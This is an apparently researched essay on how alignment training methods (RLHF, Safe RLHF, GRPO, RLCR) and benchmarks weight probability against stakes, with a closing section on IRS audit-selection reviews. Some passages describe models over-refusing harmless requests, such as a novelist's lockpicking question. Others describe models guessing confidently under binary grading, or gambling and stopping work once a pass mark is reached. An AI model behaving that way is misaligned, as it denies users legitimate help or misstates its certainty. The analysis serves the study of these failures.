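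If each person votes only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. To see where the loss comes from, suppose β is 5 and a fifth of users gain 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. Everyone else gains nothing from A and 0.1 from every other answer. The minority votes for A 99 percent of the time and the majority 38 percent of the time, so A wins almost exactly half its votes and looks no better than the other answers. But its average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but they can't vote for A more than 100 percent of the time.

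RLHF has a worse guarantee. When β is large, its distortion can reach about β, twice the best possible. Developers usually require the chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The scores fit best for the answers that appear in the most votes, which may not be the answers the chatbot can choose between.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in an average vote. It would still choose A in the 60/40 example if everyone voted consistently. These figures are worst cases, so they don't measure how much benefit real chatbots lose.

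In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into one simulated vote per person, trained several methods on the votes and used other people's ratings to calculate how much each group gained. Compared with picking coffees at random, methods that chose for everyone at once raised the average benefit but made several groups worse off. In the group that did worst, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.12 for random choice.

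Their own method learns what to serve to each of several overlapping groups, such as coffee experts or people with children. It reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. Similarly, a chatbot that knew which students had low incomes could tell them about the Pell Grant without bothering everyone else. But Brodkey and colleagues prove that when a person's known characteristics reveal nothing about what they want, the worst case is as bad as before.

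### Asking people how much they care

Whitfill and Slocum propose recording how much people prefer an answer, as well as their votes for which answer is better. In one of their examples, a model wins on two questions out of three through improvements worth 0.2 each, while its rival wins the third by fixing a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. They prove that no method can always choose the better model from votes alone. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on every question but disagree about which questions matter most. Their votes would be identical, so any method would choose the same model for both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them.

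They asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. According to the labelers, this took about 6 to 10 percent longer than voting. The model then learns scores whose gap is as close as possible to the stated amount w, by minimising

(r_better − r_worse − w)².

The researchers compared training on amounts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a chatbot on votes without a separate reward model. The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three questions, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on votes. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts selected the preferred model 92 percent of the time and training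 on votes 33 percent.

The gains were smaller when the researchers trained a real chatbot on the labelers' judgments. It produced the preferred answer about equally often with either method, 51.6 percent of the time with amounts and 51.1 percent with votes. When each case was weighted by the amount at stake, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. Training on amounts did better when one answer was substantially better, but worse when the answers differed only in style, at 55.6 percent against 66.7 percent for votes. Overall, training on amounts left the number of mistakes about the same but shifted them toward things that mattered less to the labelers.

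### Recording the strength of a vote

A cheaper approach is to ask people whether an answer is slightly better, better or much better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published a data set of such judgments and tested ways of training on them. One was the margin loss, which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 model. It subtracts the strength of the preference, m, inside the formula:

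−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

The researchers also proposed a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by m. Other developers use soft labels, which treat a stronger preference as a higher probability of winning. For example, "slightly better" might become 75 percent and "significantly better" 95 percent.

These methods can give opposite results in the 60/40 example. Suppose the sixty mark A as slightly better, coded as 1, and the forty give B the highest rating, coded as 3.

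| Training loss | Fitted gap | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary votes | 0.41 | A |
| Margin | 0.40 | A |
| Soft labels | 0.12 | B |
| Squared error on amounts | 0.60 | B |
| Scaled | 0.69 | B |

The margin loss barely changes the result because a vote's pull on the scores cannot exceed 1, however large its margin. The scaled loss multiplies the pull, so a strong vote counts as much as three mild ones. The gap of 0.69 is ln(120/60), the logarithm of the ratio of total benefits.

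RewardBench tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A model trained with ordinary votes and one trained with the margin loss both scored 91.5, and one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. The test only checks the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a larger gap between them means a stronger preference.

In preparing their data, Wang and colleagues also removed much of the disagreement that makes strength important. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged only the three most similar judgments. If five people from the 60/40 population judged A and B, three would probably mark A as slightly better and two mark B as much better. Averaging the three most similar judgments gives "A is slightly better", whereas averaging all five favours B by 0.6.

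The researchers also dropped pairs on which the remaining judgments differed widely or averaged about zero. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. These steps make sense if disagreement is mostly error, but they discard useful information when people want different things.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose the margins and weights by hand. Their model learns from the data how large a gap in scores corresponds to each level of preference. On new data it predicted the level to within one step about 85 percent of the time. But it uses the same boundaries for everyone, so it assumes that "much better" means the same thing to all annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers strength from signals such as how long someone takes to choose, rather than from stated strength, and makes only local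 comparisons because such signals are noisy.

### Can anyone compare the amounts?

People use rating scales differently, so one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Whitfill and Slocum therefore use money, a familiar scale, and divide each labeler's amounts by how much they vary. This works if people differ only in how they use the scale. But if the forty feel three times as strongly as the sixty about everything, dividing makes the two groups' preferences look equally strong, and the sixty win again. You can't tell from the ratings alone whether someone tends to use large numbers or has more at stake.

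Measuring preferences in money also gives more weight to people who have more of it. A low-income student may need information about the Pell Grant more than anyone, but be able to offer very little for it. Whitfill and Slocum largely avoid this problem because they aim to satisfy one developer, whom the labelers represent. Their experiments therefore support collecting amounts, but don't test whether amounts from different people can be added together.

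People could also exaggerate. If the sixty claimed to prefer A by 3 units instead of 1, A would win by 180 to 120. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that in the worst case, a single dishonest labeler can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method that maximises total benefit. The paper also proves that a method that gives none of its k labelers a reason to lie achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit.

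As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using the median of the labelers' estimated preferences, which one person can't move far. Under further assumptions, labelers then have little reason to lie. But the median person in the 60/40 example prefers A by 1 unit, so the method would choose A, the majority's preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes another solution, which is to count only which answer each person prefers. Exaggerating then has no effect, but the votes again don't record how much each person prefers that answer.

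Under RLHF, people can also gain by misreporting ordinary votes. In the example with three answers, the sixty could make A win by claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average from 70 to 40 percent. Whitfill and Slocum suggest giving labelers a fixed budget, so that overstating one preference leaves less for the others. Paid labelers may also have less reason to exaggerate than users who will be affected by the result.

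A deeper objection is that nobody can verify whether one person's unit of benefit equals another's. Economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons make sense. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises the two best-known results. Kenneth Arrow proved that without comparisons between people, no rule for combining their rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions, such as not letting one person decide everything. Amartya Sen showed that allowing some comparisons makes more rules possible. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) sets out one kind of comparison that uses only gains and losses, so it doesn't require knowing who is better off overall.

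Counting votes still involves comparing people, because it gives every preference the same weight. In the 60/40 example, choosing A produces more benefit only if a unit is worth less than half as much to the forty as to the sixty. A developer may be unsure of the exact ratio but still confident that it is above one half.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A small group of fanatics could outweigh everyone else if their reported benefits were large enough. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total benefit while limiting how much any person or group can lose. Such a limit protects the majority from fanatics and can also protect a minority. In the 60/40 example, a rule that nobody may lose more than 2 units would exclude A.

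### Scoring harm by kind and degree

Developers face the same choice when they train chatbots to avoid harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a data set from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a dangerous answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the dangerous answer higher 4 percent of the time. A model trained on all the comparisons did so 25 percent of the time, because dangerous answers often seemed more helpful.

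Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained separate models for helpfulness and harm. Annotators labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then judged which answer in each pair was more harmful. The harm model gives each answer a cost, c, and its loss for a pair is

−log σ(c_worse − c_better) − log σ(s_worse × c_worse) − log σ(s_better × c_better),

where s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the answers by harm. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, so the sign of the cost shows whether an answer is unsafe and its size shows how bad it is.

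However, the size of the cost still comes from annotators' votes. If annotators always agree that a bomb recipe is worse than an insult, and that an insult is worse than a mild joke, their votes can't be used to tell which difference is larger. The cost is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but it doesn't measure the amount of harm.

The researchers trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 percent. Using only a safe-or-unsafe classifier as the harm score reduced harm much less. But the 2.5 percent figure counts every harmful answer equally, and a limit on the average allows many very safe answers to offset one very harmful one.

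Several later methods changed the safety limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the chatbot meets the limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. The paper's own method balances helpfulness against harm while the chatbot writes each answer, without changing the chatbot's training.

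Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) went back to a yes-or-no label in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They argue that ranking can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because other answers are even safer. They expect the comparisons to dominate because five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels. But the formula above counts the labels again in every comparison, which should prevent this if the model can set each cost freely.

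Their examples of actual errors are more convincing. A novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the chatbot replies that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model rated this harmless answer unsafe, with a cost of 0.80, apparently because of words such as "lockpick". The new classifier gave it 0.05 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). People preferred the chatbot trained with the new classifier to the Safe RLHF one in about 60 percent of comparisons. But Pandit and colleagues also changed how training penalises harm, so that preference may not be due to the yes-or-no label.

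The new cost is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be unsafe, so instructions for a stink bomb and for a nerve agent would both score close to 1 if the classifier labeled both unsafe with high confidence. The researchers also label any answer that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user intends. So the people most likely to be wrongly refused are those with innocent reasons for asking about dangerous things, including novelists researching a story.

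## Reinforcement learning on outcomes: success rate and amount at stake

When a model solves a maths problem or writes a program, software can often check the answer against a known solution or run the program through tests, so developers don't need people to compare answers. They then train the model to pass these checks more often. This is reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends on the final result and not on the steps taken. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so it is a probability target. A developer could instead base the reward on how much each result is worth, which would make it a magnitude target.

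### Average success and expected value

Let p be the probability that the model passes a given task. The pass/fail objective is the average of p over all tasks. The graded objective is the expected value of the results, which can include negative amounts for results that do damage. If a task is worth w when the model passes it and nothing otherwise, the graded objective is the average of

w × p,

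which is the same multiplication as the size of a debt times the chance of it.

Suppose a company has 900 small tasks and 100 large ones from 1,000 customers. The customer loses 1 unit if a small task fails and 10 units if a large one fails. The company is choosing between two policies, or ways a trained model might behave.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Small tasks failed | 20 of 900 | 0 |
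| Large tasks failed | 0 | 10 of 100 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 1% |
| Expected loss per task | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Pass/fail training favours policy B, although its expected loss is five times that of policy A. Switching from A to B also moves the loss from customers with small tasks to customers with large ones. Under policy A, about one in 45 customers with small tasks loses 1 unit. Under policy B, only customers with large tasks lose anything, and one in ten of them loses 10 units. If the company tracks only its success rate, the switch will look like an improvement.

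The two objectives conflict only when the model can't get every task right. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that a flexible enough model would answer every question correctly and so reach the best possible result under any objective that rises with p. The same is true of an objective that weights tasks by value. Real models get some tasks wrong, and training effort used on one kind of task could have improved performance on another. A tax office faces a similar limit because it can carry out only so many audits.

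### How group normalisation reweights tasks

Even a developer who does put amounts into the reward may find that they have no effect, because of how a common training method processes them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same prompt several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward, R. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

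Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

On average, the basic update moves the model in the direction that raises its chance of success, p, fastest. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let ∇ stand for the gradient, the change in the model's settings that raises a quantity fastest. The update is R × ∇log π(y), averaged over the answers the model gives, where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), weighting each answer by its probability cancels the π(y), and the average is the sum of ∇π(y) over all the correct answers. The probabilities of the correct answers add up to p, so this sum is ∇p.

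Subtracting the mean leaves this average unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so subtracting the same number from every reward cancels out. Dividing by the standard deviation does change it. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so each prompt contributes

∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

This is the gradient of 2 × arcsin(√p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1 / √(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore maximises the average of that function instead of the average of p.

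Davis and Recht reach the same formula by assuming that the group's mean and standard deviation equal their true values. They also leave out the small constant that developers add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The larger that constant is, the closer the objective comes to average success. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine version to p itself.

The division multiplies the gradient by 2 for a prompt the model gets right half the time, and by 4.6 for one it gets right 5 or 95 percent of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a "question-level difficulty bias" because it gives extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, drops the division.

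Real groups are small, often 8 or 16 answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact update for a group of G answers of which k are right. The update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and under GRPO its size is proportional to the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its update size is proportional to the standard deviation squared. With one right answer out of eight, the update is 66 percent as large as with four out of eight under GRPO, and 44 percent as large under Dr. GRPO. Evenly split groups still produce the largest updates under GRPO, but by a smaller margin than under Dr. GRPO.

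When all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the update is zero. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen to 44 percent of groups of eight answers on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates. They also calculate that dividing by the standard deviation raises extreme prompts' share of the total gradient from 13.9 to 24.7 percent.

### Why the stakes cancel

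Suppose a developer decides that one task matters 100 times as much as the others and multiplies its reward for success by 100. If two of the eight answers in a group are right, their rewards rise from 1 to 100, and the other six rewards don't change.

| Reward for success | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
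| 100 | 25 | 43.3 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Multiplying every reward on a prompt by w also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by w, so w cancels:

(wR − wp) / (w√(p(1 − p))) = (R − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

Rewards of {0, 1} and {0, 100} therefore train the model identically, apart from the tiny effect of the constant in the denominator. Davis and Recht consider only right-or-wrong rewards and don't discuss stakes, but the cancellation follows from their definition of the advantage, which Liu and colleagues also use.

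The next table shows how much each training rule multiplies the gradient of p for a $1 task that the model passes 5 percent of the time and a $100 task that it passes half the time.

| What training maximises | $1 task, 5% success | $100 task, 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO's objective, even with dollar rewards | 4.6 | 2 |
| Expected dollars | 1 | 100 |

With dollar rewards, GRPO gives the $1 task more than twice the weight of the $100 task. The developer might wrongly believe the model was learning to maximise revenue. The tax office has a similar problem when it trains on the logarithm of debts and ends up ranking people mostly by whether they owe anything.

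*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a case of the cancellation in training. The researchers gave agents a small extra reward for predictions. When every attempt in a group failed the main task, the attempts differed mainly in this bonus, and the division scaled it up to the size of a full reward. One run collapsed even though the researchers had already reduced the bonus's coefficient to about 0.068.

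The division also removes information about how much the answers to a prompt differ in quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares three answers that score 0, 0.5 and 1 with three that score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gap between the best and worst answers is ten times as large in the first group, but both groups get the same advantages. A model would therefore learn as much from comparing a useless answer with an excellent one as from comparing two mediocre ones.

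A developer who wants to keep the division could multiply the advantages by w afterwards, or train the model on high-value tasks more often. Neither would help when all the answers in a group get the same reward. If the model fails a task 1 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of groups of eight will contain a failure. The other 92 percent provide no training signal for that task, however serious a failure would be. People who depend on the model for tasks with rare but serious failures would therefore benefit least from this kind of training.

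### What newer methods do

Several recent systems have dropped the division. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts only the group's mean, although it still calls its method GRPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) does the same to remove the difficulty bias. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO to train separate specialists in fields such as maths and coding before combining them into one model. Because the name now covers both versions, an outsider can't tell from it whether a stake multiplier would have any effect.

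Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely available training library, explains that the library divides rewards by the group's standard deviation unless the user turns this off. It warns that without this division, the size of each update depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards. A developer who wants a $100 task to count for more than a $1 task would want that dependence. However, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) warns that very large rewards can make training unstable and very small ones can make it slow. Dollar amounts with a heavy tail would produce both kinds of reward.

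That paper instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, which the Hugging Face library also offers as an option. Because every prompt is divided by the same number, a $100 task still counts 100 times as much as a $1 task in the same batch. This looks like the simplest way to preserve differences in stakes while controlling the overall size of the updates. However, the researchers adopted it for stability and did not test it on tasks of different value.

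The evidence on dropping the division is mixed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* reports faster improvement and a higher peak without it. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that dropping it raised scores by an average of 0.06. But in *GDPO* (2026), a small model that had to make correct calls to software tools in a fixed format got the format right 0 percent of the time without the division, compared with 76 percent under standard GRPO and 81 percent when the researchers normalised each kind of reward separately. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the update size to each prompt.

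*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the objective altogether. Its method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With enough answers per prompt, it maximises the average of log p, so a task with a 5 percent success rate gets 20 times more weight than it would if the objective were average success. On four maths tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO, and it needed up to 19 times fewer attempts to produce a correct answer. The method assumes right-or-wrong rewards. If a developer multiplied a prompt's rewards by w, the mean would grow by the same factor and w would cancel again.

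*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) weights each answer by the exponential of its reward, divided by the group's total. Raising the stakes of a task therefore increases its influence, but only up to a limit. With two right answers out of eight, the advantage of a right answer cannot exceed 3, however large the reward for success.

These papers are mostly about changing how much hard and easy tasks count. Dropping the division lets a stake multiplier take effect, but most of these systems use the same 0-or-1 reward for every task, so there are no differences in stakes to preserve.

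### Gambling when behind and playing safe when ahead

A tax model only predicts debts, but a model trained by reinforcement learning can change the outcome it is judged on. If the checker reduces a graded result to pass or fail, training can affect how much risk the model takes.

Suppose a checker scores each piece of work out of 100, and the pass mark is 60. On a hard task, the model can choose a safe method that always scores 50 or a risky one with a 20 percent chance of scoring 70 and an 80 percent chance of scoring 0. On an easy task, it can choose a safe method that always scores 65 or an ambitious one with a 90 percent chance of scoring 100 and a 10 percent chance of scoring 0.

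| Task | Method | Chance of passing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Safe | 0% | 50 |
| Hard | Gamble | 20% | 14 |
| Easy | Safe | 100% | 65 |
| Easy | Ambitious | 90% | 90 |

Pass/fail training favours the gamble on the hard task, because a score of 50 earns no more reward than 0, and the safe method on the easy task, because 100 earns no more than 65. Training on the average score reverses both choices. Pass/fail training creates the same incentives partway through a task. An agent that is below the pass mark and running out of time risks no reward by trying a drastic change. An agent that has already passed gets no more reward for further work.

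The gambles leave four in five people with hard tasks with nothing, when they could have had work that was half right. People with easy tasks get results that barely pass. This is reasonable if the value of the work jumps at the pass mark, as it might for a program that either runs or doesn't. It is harder to justify for a summary or a research report, which someone could still use if it fell a little short.

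The arithmetic predicts that training would reward these strategies, but a model might not find them in practice. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for half of this prediction. It notes that the objective gives no further reward for improving an answer that has passed the threshold, and that a model can do well at the chosen threshold while still doing poorly at higher ones.

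Their own method, TailRL, uses every possible pass mark at once. As with debts, the average score equals the sum of the chances of exceeding each mark. TailRL adds up the logarithms of those chances instead, which gives more weight to high marks that the model rarely reaches. Its weights grow in proportion to the rewards, so a stake multiplier would still affect training unless the developer first rescaled every task to the same range.

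In one experiment, researchers trained models to make programs run faster. Models trained with GRPO and with another standard method ended up copying the program they were given, which is safe but gives no speedup. The TailRL model achieved a 7.7-fold speedup, taking the best of 1,024 attempts.

But TailRL also encourages a kind of gambling. A model that always scores 0.5 has the same average as one that scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, but TailRL strongly favours the second because the first never scores above 0.5. That is the right choice for someone who can generate many answers and keep the best, but it would be a poor one for a patient who gets a single answer and can't check it.

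### Putting a price on wrong answers

Right-or-wrong grading also encourages a model to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that awards 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A student who doesn't know someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point by guessing, and no chance by writing "I don't know". The researchers asked a leading open model for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

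They argue that most benchmarks grade this way, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. They think developers should change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few specialised tests for made-up facts won't remove the incentive to guess. They also show that a model will make errors after its initial training on text, even if the text contains no mistakes, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn.

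Elkan's rule for acting without a budget shows how a penalty would change the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

c / (c + 1).

With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right is enough to justify answering, but with a penalty of 3, the chance has to be above 75 percent. A developer could set the penalty c higher for questions about drug doses than for questions about film trivia, so that the standard of evidence rises with the harm a wrong answer might do.

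Under GRPO, a penalty for wrong answers has an effect only if some answers in the group say "I don't know". If every answer is either right or wrong, rewards of {1, −3} and {1, 0} give identical advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. A model that never says "I don't know" therefore won't learn to do so from a penalty of any size. In a group of eight with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", a penalty of 3 gives the "I don't know" an advantage of 0.90, so training encourages it. With no penalty, its advantage is −0.58, the same as a wrong answer's.

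Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, take a different approach, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and also states its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R − (q − R)²,

where R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence gets −0.81, and one given with 10 percent confidence gets −0.01.

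If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model states q = p. Because p² rises with p, the reward encourages the model both to report its confidence accurately and to choose the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty for miscalibration can instead reward the model more for a wrong answer. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would receive −0.19 on average even if the model stated q = 0.5, but the model could receive 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating q = 0.

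The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many answers would be uncertain. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
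|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the questions used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other questions, RLCR made the model's confidence more reliable than before training, while training on right/wrong rewards made it less reliable, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument. Training a second model to estimate the first one's confidence provides some of the benefit without changing the reward. This reduced the calibration error to 0.07 on the original questions but only to 0.24 on the others, and it requires running two models.

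GRPO's division cancels a stake multiplier but not the confidence penalty, because the penalty varies between answers to the same prompt. But RLCR penalizes false confidence equally on every question, whether it concerns a drug dose or a film, so the people who ask the most consequential questions get no extra protection. They can still use the model's stated confidence to decide when to act on an answer. Someone deciding whether to take a drug can demand 99 percent, while 60 might be enough to settle a bet.

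### Counting tasks and counting dollars

Developers use benchmarks to choose between models, so how a benchmark adds up its results matters, along with the training reward. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Its main score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's.

That score counts every project equally, so it doesn't measure how much of the total pay an agent could earn. If a test had 90 projects worth $100 each and 10 worth $5,000 each, an agent that completed 41 of the $100 projects would earn 7 percent of the money. An agent that completed all the $5,000 projects and 31 of the $100 ones would have the same score of 41 percent but earn 90 percent of the money. With only 11 of the $100 projects instead of 31, it would score 21 percent and still earn 87 percent, so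 ranking agents by dollars could reverse their order.

*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes OpenAI's SWE-Lancer as a set of more than 1,400 programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total, or about $700 each. Because each job has a price, an evaluator can report either the share of jobs a model completes or the amount it would have earned. If a model's share of the money is lower than its share of the jobs, the jobs it fails pay more on average than the ones it completes.

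*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office work, calculates three totals from the same results. One counts each task equally, another multiplies each task's score by the hours a person would need, and the third by an estimate of the task's price. The last two totals can differ a great deal. An hour of filing by a clerk paid $15 and an hour of drafting by a lawyer paid $150 count equally by time, but the lawyer's hour counts ten times as much by price.

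Weighting by dollars favours the tasks of those who pay most. If a bank pays $5,000 for a task and a small charity pays $50, raising the success rate on the bank's task by one percentage point counts as much as raising the charity's by 100 points. A developer who selects or trains models by dollars earned would nearly always improve the bank's results first, leaving the charity with more of the failures. The charity may need the work just as badly but be unable to pay more, like the student who can pay little for information about the Pell Grant.

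Counting tasks equally also favours people with many small jobs, and it treats a failed $5,000 project as no worse than a failed $50 one. One compromise would be to adjust the prices as Caspi and colleagues adjust tax payments, by giving more weight to a dollar from someone with less money.

The price of a task can also be very different from the harm a failure would cause. Someone might pay $50 to have the instructions for a medicine translated, and a mistake could injure the people who read them. Those readers paid nothing, so neither the number of tasks nor the price paid for them reflects what the readers stand to lose.

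## Whether reviews of a specification catch the choice

A specification review checks what a system should predict or optimise, either before or during its use. Reviewers could stop an organisation from choosing by accident whether to predict likelihood or amount. The IRS provides the best-documented test of whether they do, because it reviews its audit selection every year and outside auditors have published three reports on its methods since 2024.

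### A score for "change" or "no change"

The first report, GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), covers audits of people who claim refundable credits. In fiscal year 2022, the division responsible carried out about 327,000 audits, all by mail, and the Dependent Database selected 265,000 of them.

The system first uses rules to flag returns that look wrong, for instance because two people claim the same child. A model built from patterns in past audits then scores how likely an audit of each flagged return is to end in a "change" rather than "no change", so the score has a probability target. The IRS ranks the returns by this score and works down the list until it has filled its planned workload.

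The IRS judged the system mainly by its no-change rate, which is almost the same quantity the model predicts. Such a review can show that a model predicts its target badly, but not that another target would be better.

Each year, managers, programmers and other staff meet to discuss the previous year's results and the selection criteria. GAO examined notes from these meetings and found reviews of some rules but no systematic check of all the rules, data and assumptions. Some risk scores differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The documents supporting the rules were also from 2001 and did not explain why the agency had chosen those rules. Officials responded that they had regularly evaluated how well the rules performed.

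GAO also found a flaw in how the second model, used from 2009 to 2024, calculated a return's score from the number of rules it triggered and their confidence values. Under certain conditions, a return could score lower than another even though it triggered all the same rules and more. An average would behave this way. If a return that triggers one rule with a value of 0.9 also triggers a second with a value of 0.5, its average falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Further evidence of an error would then make an audit less likely, and the overall no-change rate would not reveal this.

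### A definition of fairness based on likelihood

Reviewers also need a standard for what the system ought to do. In 2015, GAO recommended that the IRS define fairness in audit selection. According to The Washington Times (2016), the IRS declined at first, arguing that its existing controls gave enough assurance. In October 2016, it defined fairness as pursuing people who don't comply, selecting returns through an equitable process and respecting taxpayers' rights.

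The IRS policy statement *Fairness and Integrity in Enforcement Selection* (2016) describes processes that "identify the highest potential noncompliance", which could mean the returns most likely to contain an error or those with the largest errors. The IRS manual for staff who set the selection criteria, *Campus Exam Return Selection, Delivery and Monitoring* (2025), in force since January 2026, is less ambiguous. It describes an equitable process as one that selects returns "based on the likelihood of reporting errors".

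A reviewer who applied those words literally would approve a probability target but might object to a magnitude target, which can pass over people who are more likely to have made an error.

The manual is not entirely consistent, though. Its guidance for the division that audits small businesses and self-employed people refers to "the probability of substantial error", which implies a cutoff without giving one, and moving the cutoff can change who ranks first. The manual also lists revenue protection as one of ten factors for deciding how many audits each programme should have.

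The director responsible for credit audits must certify every year that selection is impartial and fair. The certification form lists the objectives of audit selection and includes questions about how far the agency met them. Any "no" requires an explanation and a risk assessment. This procedure can uncover a failure to meet an objective, but if the objective is to find the returns most likely to contain errors, a system that ignores the size of the errors can pass every year.

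### When silence counts as success

People who don't answer the IRS's letters also make the no-change rate look better, because the IRS counts their audits as a "change". Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25 to 36 percent of the Dependent Database's audits closed because the taxpayer did not respond. The IRS also counts an audit as a change when the taxpayer's documents were insufficient, and it calls both kinds default audits. Non-response accounted for about 60 percent of default audits in fiscal year 2023. If that proportion held in the earlier years, default audits made up 42 to 60 percent of the system's audits.

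Suppose an agency compares two audit programmes, and in each of them a fifth of the people who answer turn out to owe nothing.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 100 | 100 |
| Letters unanswered | 10 | 50 |
| Answered, with no change | 18 | 10 |
| Reported no-change rate | 18% | 10% |
| No-change rate among people who answered | 20% | 20% |

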